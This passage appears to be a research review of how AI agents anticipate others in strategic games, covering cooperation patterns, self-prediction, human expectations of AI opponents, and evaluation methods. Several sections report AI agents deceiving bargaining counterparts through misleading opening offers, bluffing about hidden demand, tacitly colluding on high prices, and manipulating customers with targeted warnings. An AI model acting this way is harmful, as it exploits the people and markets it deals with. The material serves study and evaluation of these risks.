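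Affonso divided the standard deviation of the models' scores by their average to measure how much the models differed. The result was 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth. Cooperation varied much more, from 1.5% of choices for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Affonso calls this a 48-fold difference, but the ratio is large mainly because the lowest rate is close to 0. The same measure of spread, calculated from the published cooperation rates, is about 0.5, which is still nearly five times the figure for strategic depth.

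Models with similar scores for strategic depth can still make different choices. In Kim's contest, GPT-5 averaged 0.4 against other AI models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 7.4, a difference large enough to decide who wins.

One of the five games behind the depth score also has different rules from those its name suggests. Affonso calls it the 11–20 game, but under the published rules both players receive what they request only if their requests total 20 or less. Otherwise, only the player with the lower request receives it. Because each request is at least 11, the total always exceeds 20, so players should undercut each other down to 11. Affonso instead gives 15 as the equilibrium.

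For cooperation, an overall rate leaves out much of what an opponent would want to know:

| Model | All rounds | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72% | 93% | 5% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69% | 89% | 9% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 78% | 3% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54% | 72% | 2% | 47% | 2% |
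| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The prompt announced that round 10 was the last, so nobody could punish a defection there, and Gemini 3 Pro always defected in that round. An opponent that had seen it cooperate for nine rounds and expected a tenth would have been wrong. Its earlier moves in that game gave no sign that it would defect, but a record of its previous games would have shown the pattern.

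Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in most final rounds. Affonso suggests the model treats cooperation as valuable in itself, but acknowledges that it may not have applied the argument for defecting in the final round.

Affonso names the developer as the best predictor of cooperation, but it is not a very good one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made 20 of the 25 models. Predicting the average cooperation rate of these 20 models for each of them would give an average error of 18 points. Using each developer's own average would reduce the error only to 16 points, even though those averages come from the same models being predicted.

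Predicting a new model's choices from its predecessor's is also unreliable. The cooperation rate fell from 39% of choices for GPT-4.1 Mini to 6% for GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 29% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Part of the variation between models comes from their opponents. Nine of the strongest models faced only fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while the other 16 also played one another. Opponents cooperated in 72% of the rounds before Claude Opus 4.6's choices but in only 50% of those before Claude Haiku 4.5's. If Haiku had responded to cooperation and defection as it did, but met Opus's mix of the two, the gap between them would have been about 17 points instead of 32. (This overcorrects somewhat, because a model that cooperates more also gets more cooperation in return.)

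A model's response to each kind of move is therefore more useful for prediction than its overall cooperation rate. An opponent can expect most of these models to answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. The exceptions include GPT-5 Nano, which almost never cooperates, and Llama 3.3 70B, which cooperated slightly more often after a defection (22%) than after cooperation (14%).

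Models can also disagree in coordination games. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) asked two models 100 times each for advice on a weakest-link game. Four players each divide 20 hours between a private project, which pays them one coin per hour, and a joint project. The joint project pays every player 1.6 coins for each hour put in by the player who puts in the least.

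Gemini 3 Fast recommended all 20 hours in 95 of 100 answers, while ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended 0 hours in 81. If all four players followed Gemini's usual advice, each would earn 32 coins. If one followed ChatGPT's usual advice instead, that player would earn 20 coins and the other three would earn nothing. A player advised by Gemini could therefore earn nothing if Gemini expected another developer's model to reason as it does.

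Telling a model that it faces a copy of itself doesn't reliably make it more cooperative either. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had pairs of models play a 20-round public goods game. They told each model that its opponent was "another AI agent" or a model with its own name, although the opponent was actually a different model.

When the prompt told both players to put the common good first, GPT-4o contributed 2.3 points less per round, out of 10, if it was told it was playing GPT-4o. When the prompt told both to maximise their own payoff, it contributed 3.0 points more. Both differences shrank to less than half a point after the researchers reworded the prompts and no longer asked for reasons or repeated the rules each round. For Llama 4 Maverick, the difference under the payoff-maximising prompt went from 2.0 points more to 0.5 points less.

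### Whether a model predicts itself best

A model that has no records of an opponent could predict the opponent's choice from what it would do itself in the same position. This can work only if the opponent is similar to the model and the model can predict its own choices. If models had information about themselves that other models lack, they should predict their own behaviour better than other models can.

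Early evidence suggested that a model can predict its own answers better than other models can. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models trained to predict their own answers did so better than other models trained to predict the same answers. Critics replied that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that a model is most similar to itself.

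*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) adds that a model could pass this test by working out the answer it would give and then describing it. Such a simulation would be enough to predict a copy's choice in a game, whether or not it counts as introspection.

Later studies have not found a consistent advantage. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) trained models to explain either their own behaviour or another model's, and found that models did not consistently explain their own behaviour better than other models explained it.

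Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran a larger test with 12 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. They measured, for example, how often each model dropped a correct answer when a user objected, and how this varied between subjects. They then asked the models to predict these rates, and compared questions about the model itself with questions about capable AI systems in general. These are the average correlations with the target model's behaviour in nine evaluations:

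| Source of the prediction | About itself | About AI in general |
|---|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The average behaviour of the other models, with no question to the target model at all, had a correlation of 0.53.

With the exact questions, the average of other models' predictions about themselves also did better (0.35) than the target's own prediction. This comparison favours the other models, because averaging several predictions cancels out some of their errors. Blandfort and Pawar also found that models' answers matched their own behaviour only slightly better than that of other models, by 0.02.

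A model has little chance to show self-knowledge when all models behave alike. But the models differed a great deal in two evaluations where agents had to follow a company's policies. Even with the test questions, the correlations for self-prediction in these evaluations were only 0.11 and 0.22. These forecasts were also harder to make because the models saw only the opening of each long task.

None of these evaluations was a strategic game, but they suggest that an agent about to face an unfamiliar model should look at how similar models have behaved before asking itself what it would do. Records of that particular model's behavior would be better still, especially for predicting cooperation.

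### What people expect from models

People who play against models also have to predict what their opponents will choose. For *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) ran a beauty contest with 72 students in April 2024. The students played for real money in groups of three, with p = 2/3 and a prize of £3. Each student played against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude, so the researchers could compare each student's guesses against people and against models. The students saw no results until the end.

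| | Against two students | Against ChatGPT and Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Average guess | 29 | 23 |
| Students who chose 0 | 4.2% | 15.3% |
| Average of the guesses above 0 | 30.5 | 27.2 |

Half of the students guessed lower against the models, by 18.2 points on average. Just over a third guessed higher, by 7.3 points, and the rest did not change their guess.

The order of the games may have contributed to the difference. Everyone faced the models after several contests against people, and some may have understood the game better by then. In one of the four sessions, the contest against two students came first, which left the most room for such learning. Without that session, the difference in average guesses shrank to 4.1 points and could be due to chance. The share choosing 0 still rose from 5.6% to 16.7%, but this increase also fell short of the usual threshold for significance.

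Barak and Costa-Gomes wanted to know whether better reasoners changed more. They counted a student as a strong reasoner if the student met three conditions:

- choosing 0 in at least one two-player contest, where 0 cannot lose
- finding a winning number when shown the choices of eight opponents
- making a choice in a two-player contest that fitted their own forecast of the other students' choices

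Twelve students met all three. They were more likely than the others to choose 0 against the models, but the evidence is weak and the published figures are inconsistent. One count gives four strong reasoners among the 11 students who chose 0, but the breakdown of those students' reasons implies six.

The researchers asked students to explain the numbers they chose against the models. Six of those who chose 0 expected the models to reason their way to 0 or to know the game already. Four expected the players to cooperate by all choosing 0 and sharing the prize. The three players would tie on any number they all chose, but 0 is the only one where no player could gain by switching to a lower number.

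Both explanations overestimated the models. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Claude 2 each chose 50. In its answer, ChatGPT described the middle of the range as a reasonable choice and confused the contest with another game.

The students' mistake did not hurt their results. In a group of three, if both opponents choose 50, any lower guess wins, including 0. In a group of 18 with 17 models choosing 50, a player who guessed 0 would lose, because the target would be 31.5, which is closer to 50.

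People also seem to expect more from opponents who take advice from AI. *How do individuals interact with AI advisor in strategic reasoning?* (Di Cagno and Lin, 2025) reports an experiment in which some participants in a four-stage beauty contest had a ChatGPT adviser based on the level-k model. Their opponents overestimated the AI's abilities and responded with deeper reasoning. How much the advice helped participants depended on their scores on the cognitive reflection test.

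The possibility that others are using AI may be enough to change people's choices. Atella-Suri and Kube compared two groups of about 80 people who were not allowed to use AI. They told one group that nobody was allowed to use it and the other that some other players might.

In a public goods game, the first group contributed an average of 9.5 tokens out of 20, and the second contributed 7.4, or 22% less. In the weakest-link game, people in the first group put 12.6 hours into the joint project, and those in the second put in 10.4. The researchers had predicted that the second group would put in more hours, because they thought people would expect AI users to see the benefit of coordinating on 20 hours.

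People's forecasts of what others would do explain only part of this. In the weakest-link game, the second group expected others to put in about two hours less. In the public goods game, it expected others to contribute only half a token less, which could easily be due to chance. But this group felt less close to the other players and thought that others would consider a smaller contribution appropriate. A model that predicted choices only from what people expect of one another would fail to predict most of the drop in contributions.

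### A moving target

Suppose a forecaster knows exactly how people play a large beauty contest among themselves. With p = 2/3 and the Bonn students' average of 36.7, the best guess is 24.5. Now a model joins, the organisers announce it, and some of the players switch to 0. If a share s switches and these players had previously guessed like everyone else, the new average is

(1 − s) × 36.7

The forecast of the average is then too high by s × 36.7, and the guess based on it by two-thirds of that:

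| Share switching to 0 | New average | New target | Error in the forecast | Error in the guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7 | 24.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 11% | 32.7 | 21.8 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 25% | 27.5 | 18.4 | 9.2 | 6.1 |
| 50% | 18.4 | 12.2 | 18.4 | 12.2 |

The second row uses the rise in zero choices that Barak and Costa-Gomes found. An error of 2.7 points is small compared with the differences between groups of students, but a guess that far off could easily lose a contest with thousands of entries.

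The error is smaller if the players who switch were already guessing low, as strong reasoners may have been. If a quarter of the players switch and their earlier guesses averaged 20, the overall average falls by only 5 points and the guess is 3.3 points too high.

People who don't switch to 0 may also lower their guesses. In Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment, the average guess fell from 29.2 to 23.0. The increase in guesses of 0 would by itself have lowered the average only to 25.8, so a forecaster who allowed for nothing else would have missed nearly half of the change.

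More data from human-only games, such as those in BehaviorBench, would not correct this error, even if forecasts for those games became very accurate. To measure the shift, researchers need games in which people know that a model is playing.

That correction could become outdated as people learn how models play. Students who found out that ChatGPT and Claude both chose 50 would have had good reason to guess higher in a larger contest against them. A forecaster who still expected the presence of models to lower people's guesses would then predict guesses that were too low.

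## What this means for AI agents that anticipate or manipulate others

A wrong forecast can cost an agent almost nothing or much of its earnings, depending on the game and the direction of the error. This loss is easy to calculate in the 11–20 game because Arad and Rubinstein published how often students made each request. On average, a request earns the amount requested plus 20 shekels times the share of students who requested exactly one shekel more.

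Arad and Rubinstein also gave 72 other students a second version, in which a player who asks for 20 gets the bonus if the other player asks for 11. The average earnings below are a new calculation from both sets of choices:

| Request | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 11.0 | 12.6 | 14.2 | 14.2 | 16.2 | 22.4 | 23.0 | 20.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
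| Second version | 11.2 | 12.0 | 13.2 | 14.0 | 15.8 | 18.0 | 21.4 | 27.4 | 21.6 | 20.2 |

In the first version, 17 was both the most common request and the best one. A player who goes one step further and requests 16 loses only 0.6 shekels, but a player who requests 15 loses 6.8. Players who stop too early, by requesting more than 17, lose at most 3 shekels. The sample was only 108 students, so 16 could easily do better than 17 in another class, but 15 would almost certainly still be a bad request.

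The students played the two versions differently, even though both have the same Nash equilibrium and a player who relied on it would treat them as the same game. In the second version, 47% of the students asked for 19, compared with 12% in the first, and the best request moved to 18. An agent that had learned to ask for 17 in the first version would give up 6 shekels per game in the second.

The value of a forecast also depends on whether it describes a population or a person. A player with no forecast can earn 20 by asking for 20. Knowing exactly how often students make each request would raise average earnings to 23, and also knowing what each opponent will request would raise them to 35.7. Most of the possible gain in this game therefore comes from predicting individuals, and models are much worse at this than at predicting populations.

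### When deeper reasoning becomes exploitation

Undercutting takes nothing from the other player in the 11–20 game, but in many other games one player gains at the other's expense. Zhang and Sarkar warn that in those games, agents that reason more deeply can exploit those that reason less deeply. They cite *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024), which tested this with simulated agents that were not language models.

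In the main simulation, a sender divides a sum of money with a receiver twelve times. If the receiver rejects an offer, both get nothing for that round. The receiver knows of two kinds of sender: one that starts with very low offers and raises them after rejections, and one that makes random offers. The receiver rejects low offers from the first kind to get better ones, but accepts any offer from the second because rejecting offers wouldn't lead to better ones.

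A sender that reasons more deeply can simulate this reasoning. It opens with a high offer, which a bargaining sender would almost never make, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting. In the simulations, the sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

The trick works because the researchers built the sender to know exactly how the receiver forms beliefs and acts on them. The same sender would earn little against someone who rejects every low offer, no matter who makes it. Teo notes that people often reject offers below about 30% of the sum. Deeper reasoning therefore helps only an agent that also knows how its opponent reasons. Similarly, in Zhang and Sarkar's own games, a player who overestimated the opponent's depth often earned less than one who made no prediction.

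A shallow agent can also defend itself without understanding the trick. Alon and colleagues gave the receiver two checks: whether the sender's offers look like those of any kind of sender it knows, and whether it is earning as much as it should expect from that kind. If no known kind passes both checks, the receiver rejects all further offers. This would cost both of them money, so the sender, which can foresee it, makes better offers. The checks narrowed the gap between the sender's and receiver's earnings. If they are too strict, the receiver also stops dealing with senders whose offers really are random, and earns less.

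In fair two-player games where one side wins exactly what the other loses, such as rock–paper–scissors, an agent can avoid losing on average just by playing the equilibrium strategy, however deeply its opponent reasons.

### Predicting a choice and changing it

The deeper sender predicted what the receiver would do, and its first offer also changed what the receiver believed. To manipulate someone in this way, an agent has to predict how that person would respond to each message, offer or threat it might use, whereas anticipating a choice requires predicting what the person will do in the situation as it stands.

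Suppose an agent runs a shop and can warn customers that stock is running out. Half of the customers respond well to such warnings and half dislike them:

| | Buy without a warning | Buy after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| First half of customers | 50% | 80% |
| Second half of customers | 50% | 30% |
| All customers | 50% | 55% |

An agent with perfect records of past sales, all made without warnings, can predict that 50% of customers will buy, but not how a warning would change that. If it tries the warning on a few thousand people, it will learn that sales rise to 55% and can then warn everyone. To reach 65%, it would have to distinguish the half of customers who buy more when warned from the half who buy less, and warn only the first half. An agent can therefore manipulate a population profitably without a good model of any person in it.

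In the bargaining tests, base and aligned models predicted whether people would accept an offer, which is part of this skill, and even the best models did so only roughly. A manipulator also needs to know how the same person would have responded to a different offer. The tests did not measure this, because they used only offers that people had actually received.

Bargaining experiments are closer to how companies might use such agents. For *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), researchers recruited 216 people in the United States to trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player knew only how much each colour was worth to them and could keep part of their gains as a bonus. Language models then played the same games among themselves. Human groups achieved about 54% of the possible gains, according to *Choose Your Agent* (2026), which used the same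 game.

Groups of models gained about as much in total as groups of people. According to *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), the models made cautious proposals that others usually accepted, while people asked for more and had their proposals rejected more often. Making cautious proposals does not require predicting the other player accurately, because almost anyone will accept a generous enough offer. Since no model bargained with a person, the experiment could not show whether models can influence people.

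An agent can also change a counterpart's choice by hiding information. A buyer who expects high demand, for instance, may get a better price by bargaining like one who expects low demand. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), models bargain over supply contracts, and only the buyer knows how high demand is. In theory, whether the buyer should reveal or conceal this depends on how patient both sides are. The researchers gave the models the numbers they needed but did not explain the strategy. The experiment can show whether a model bluffs when it theoretically should, but a model could do that without predicting how its particular opponent will interpret the bluff.

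AI agents can also be the targets. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates an online shop in which an AI agent with fixed biases chooses products for customers. The platform controls how products appear, and the sellers control the descriptions. Both learned to exploit the agent's biases through simple trial and error, without coordinating with each other. This suggests that a predictable agent is easy to exploit even for opponents that have no theory of how it reasons.

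### Sellers that avoid undercutting each other

Companies have begun to let language models set prices. If two sellers both do this, each model has to anticipate how the other will respond to a price cut. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) studies this situation in a simulated market with two sellers whose products are similar but not identical. Each unit costs 1 to produce, and the cheaper seller sells more but does not take the whole market.

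In each round, the sellers set their prices at the same time. The market's demand formula gives these profits per round, with the middle row a new calculation:

| Prices | Profit of seller A | Profit of seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.92 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| A charges 1.66, B charges 1.92 | 41.0 | 20.2 |
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |

A price of 1.92 gives the sellers the highest joint profit, and 1.47 is the Nash equilibrium if they compete only once. When both charge 1.92, seller A's best response for a single round is to cut its price to 1.66, which raises its profit by 7.2. If the cut starts a price war in which both charge 1.47, A earns 11.5 less in each later round than it would if both still charged 1.92. The cut is a mistake if the price war lasts even one round, but a good move if B does not respond.

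Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents play 300 rounds of a pricing game. The agents saw up to 100 rounds of past prices, their own sales and profits, and notes they had written to themselves. They could not communicate, and the researchers did not tell them that the other seller was an AI. In every prompt, the researchers told the agents to seek high long-run profit. In one, they added a reminder not to do anything that would undermine profitability, and in another they pointed out that charging less than the competitor usually leads to more sales.

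Prices settled above the equilibrium with both prompts. With the first prompt, total profits were close to the maximum. In February 2026, the researchers retested this prompt with the newer GPT-5.2. Its average price was 1.79 and its average profit was 27.2, so better reasoning did not bring prices down to the competitive level.

To test whether the agents avoided cutting prices because they expected price wars, the researchers restarted past games at an early round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the agent's next price by 0.039 on average, while notes about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The notes clearly influenced prices, but by less than a tenth of the gap between 1.47 and 1.92. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' original notes mentioned a price war, though nearly all of those were about avoiding one.

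The price wars might not have happened either. Fish and colleagues estimated that, with the first prompt, an agent lowered its price by about 0.01 after its competitor had cut by 0.10. If the same estimate held when a seller permanently cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66, its competitor's price would eventually fall only to about 1.87. The seller would then earn about 39 per round, up from 33.8 before the cut. This calculation is rough because the estimate averages over the price changes that occurred, and a large cut could provoke a much stronger response.

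Another result points the same way. When an agent with the first prompt faced one with the second, the second agent charged less and earned more. An agent that overestimates retaliation gives up profit and won't discover its mistake if it never tries a lower price. The model that kept defecting against tit-for-tat had the same problem, but its wrong belief led it to cooperate too little.

### How fragile the high prices are

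Later tests show that these high prices depend on who the sellers are. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used versions of the open model DeepSeek R1 in a similar market. Patient agents maximise profit over many rounds, and impatient ones care only about the present:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two impatient agents | about 0% |
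| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a simple learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences between sellers in patience, information or algorithm reduced the high prices, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model tended to set a high price and the smaller one followed. Prices took longer to settle with three sellers than with two, but ended up further above the competitive level.

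The effect of patience seems to conflict with a result from Fish and colleagues, who told their agents to prefer earlier profits and found no drop in prices. But they still asked the agents to seek profits over many periods, and the agents wrote about price wars in their notes more often than before. Keppo and colleagues instead gave their agents different time horizons, which probably changed the agents' goals more.

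How a company sets up its agent can matter as much as the model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), the cheapest seller takes the whole market, so both sellers have a strong reason to undercut. Agents that saw every past price and chose a new one each round still kept prices high. Other agents saw only summaries and chose the probabilities of charging different prices over the next 25 or 50 rounds. When two of these agents competed, their prices drifted towards competitive levels.

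The second kind of agent also earned more than several standard learning algorithms, which can need millions of rounds to settle. It undercut them while they were still experimenting. Bichler and colleagues explained much of this with a simple rule that mostly repeats recent prices, shifts towards those that have paid well and rarely tries higher ones. The rule contains no reasoning about the opponent, so exploiting a slow learner may require only learning faster. The advantage largely disappeared against algorithms that also used the competitor's prices to work out what every other price would have earned.

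High prices alone are poor evidence that agents anticipate each other. In the same market, two copies of a standard algorithm called UCB also stayed near the highest allowed price, although UCB does not predict what its competitor will do. It favours prices that have earned well or that it has rarely tried.

*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) argues that GPT-4 agents keep prices high intentionally. In the study, firms chose how much to produce and invest, and the leading firms held back production. Part of the evidence is that the agents picked the most profitable level of investment in 99.8% of decisions, which makes poor calculation an unlikely cause. But an agent can calculate investment perfectly and still misjudge how its competitors would respond if it produced more.

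Anyone trying to prevent high prices needs to know whether they come from accurate forecasts, exaggerated worries about price wars or a simple learning rule, even though the cause makes no difference to customers. More accurate forecasts would lead agents to undercut competitors more often if those competitors rarely retaliate, and less often if they often retaliate.

### A model that changes the market without being used

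An agent can also affect a market just by being available. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, studied this with records of about 80,000 simulated games between 13 language models. They imagined two people, Alice and Bob, who each choose a model to bargain for them, while a regulator sets the rules, such as how many rounds there are and whether the models may exchange messages. In one example, the regulator wants the fairest outcome and four models are available at first:

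| Situation | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release, original rules | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| After the release, original rules | – | – | 0.976 |
| After the release, new rules | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.990 |

Alice releases a fifth model. Under the original rules she would use it and the outcome would become less fair, so the regulator changes the rules. Under the new rules, neither player uses the new model, but Alice ends up with more than before and Bob with less. The researchers call this the poisoned apple effect.

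When the calculation was repeated for more than 50,000 releases, one player often gained while the other lost. In up to about three in ten of those cases, the cause was a model that nobody ended up using. This share rose when the regulator could also ban one model. In bargaining games with a regulator that aimed for fairness, it went from 25.0% to 40.6%, because a release could change both the best rules and the best ban.

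These results depend on Shapira and colleagues' strong assumption that both players choose their models according to a Nash equilibrium and that the regulator knows this. Suppose Alice would have kept using her old model out of habit. The original rules would then have remained perfectly fair, and the regulator would have caused Bob's loss by overestimating how rationally Alice would choose. The calculations also don't model anyone deciding strategically which models to release, so they show that a release could have this effect, not that any developer has tried it.

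### What better models of people would change

An AI agent that predicts people poorly is less effective at manipulating them, but it is also a worse partner and adviser. GPT-4 failed to alternate with a partner in the battle of the sexes, and two chatbots gave opposite advice on the weakest-link game. An adviser that expects other players to be more rational than they are could tell a client to ask for 15 in the 11–20 game, which would earn the client less than asking for 20 without any advice.

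Further training on records of human behaviour could reduce both limits, though perhaps not equally. In BehaviorBench, such training made models much better at matching populations but hardly better at predicting individuals. In the 11–20 game, this would help an agent earn 23 shekels instead of 20, but bring it little closer to the 35.7 it could earn by predicting each opponent's choice. Matching populations would be enough to give sensible general advice, or to choose the one message that works best on a large audience. Tailoring the message to each person would need information about that person, such as past conversations or purchases.

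To manipulate people, an agent would also need data on how they respond to flattery, threats or false claims, and records of standard games contain little of this. A company that sends customers different messages at random and keeps the results would have that information. Access to such records may therefore matter more for manipulation than general skill at predicting people.

### Checking an agent's forecasts

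An agent's earnings do not reveal how well it predicts others, so a test should score its forecasts separately. The evaluator asks for a forecast before each choice and works out the best reply to it. The total loss then has two parts:

loss from the forecast = earnings of the best choice − earnings of the best reply to the forecast

loss from the choice = earnings of the best reply to the forecast − earnings of the actual choice

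Here are three imaginary agents that play the first version of the 11–20 game against Arad and Rubinstein's students:

| Agent | Expects everyone to request | Best reply | Actual request | Loss from the forecast | Loss from the choice | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 17 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 23.0 |
| B | 16 | 15 | 17 | 6.8 | −6.8 | 23.0 |
| C | 17 | 16 | 20 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 20.0 |

Agents A and B earn the same, but B succeeds only because it ignores a bad forecast. C forecasts much better than B but fails to use its forecast. More training data on people might help B, while C first needs to act on its predictions. Zhang and Sarkar separated forecasts from replies in a similar way.

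The forecasts also need an accuracy score, separate from the score for the replies. C correctly names the most common request, 17, but A's forecast leads to a slightly better reply. Asking an agent for the probability of every possible request would show whether it understands how choices are distributed or has just found a number that leads to a good reply.

To learn whether an agent models its particular opponent, the evaluator can give it another opponent's history and see whether it earns less. If it earns just as much, it is probably using a tactic that works on most opponents. To test for manipulation, the evaluator should have the agent predict how its counterpart would respond to several messages, then send one at random and compare the prediction with the actual response. In a simulated market, the evaluator can make the agent cut its price and check whether the competitor retaliates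 as the agent predicted. Tests with human participants should use harmless messages and small stakes.

Evaluators can test whether an agent relies on theory or on knowledge of people by using pairs of games with the same equilibrium but different human behaviour, such as the two versions of the 11–20 game. An agent that knows how people play should ask for 17 in one version and 18 in the other. Evaluators should also test the whole system as the company will use it, with the same memory, data and kinds of competitor, because Bichler and colleagues found that examining the model and its prompt is not enough.

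Asking an agent to predict another player's move can change how the agent plays. GPT-4 coordinated better when it had to predict its partner's move first, so part of the test should run without asking for a prediction.
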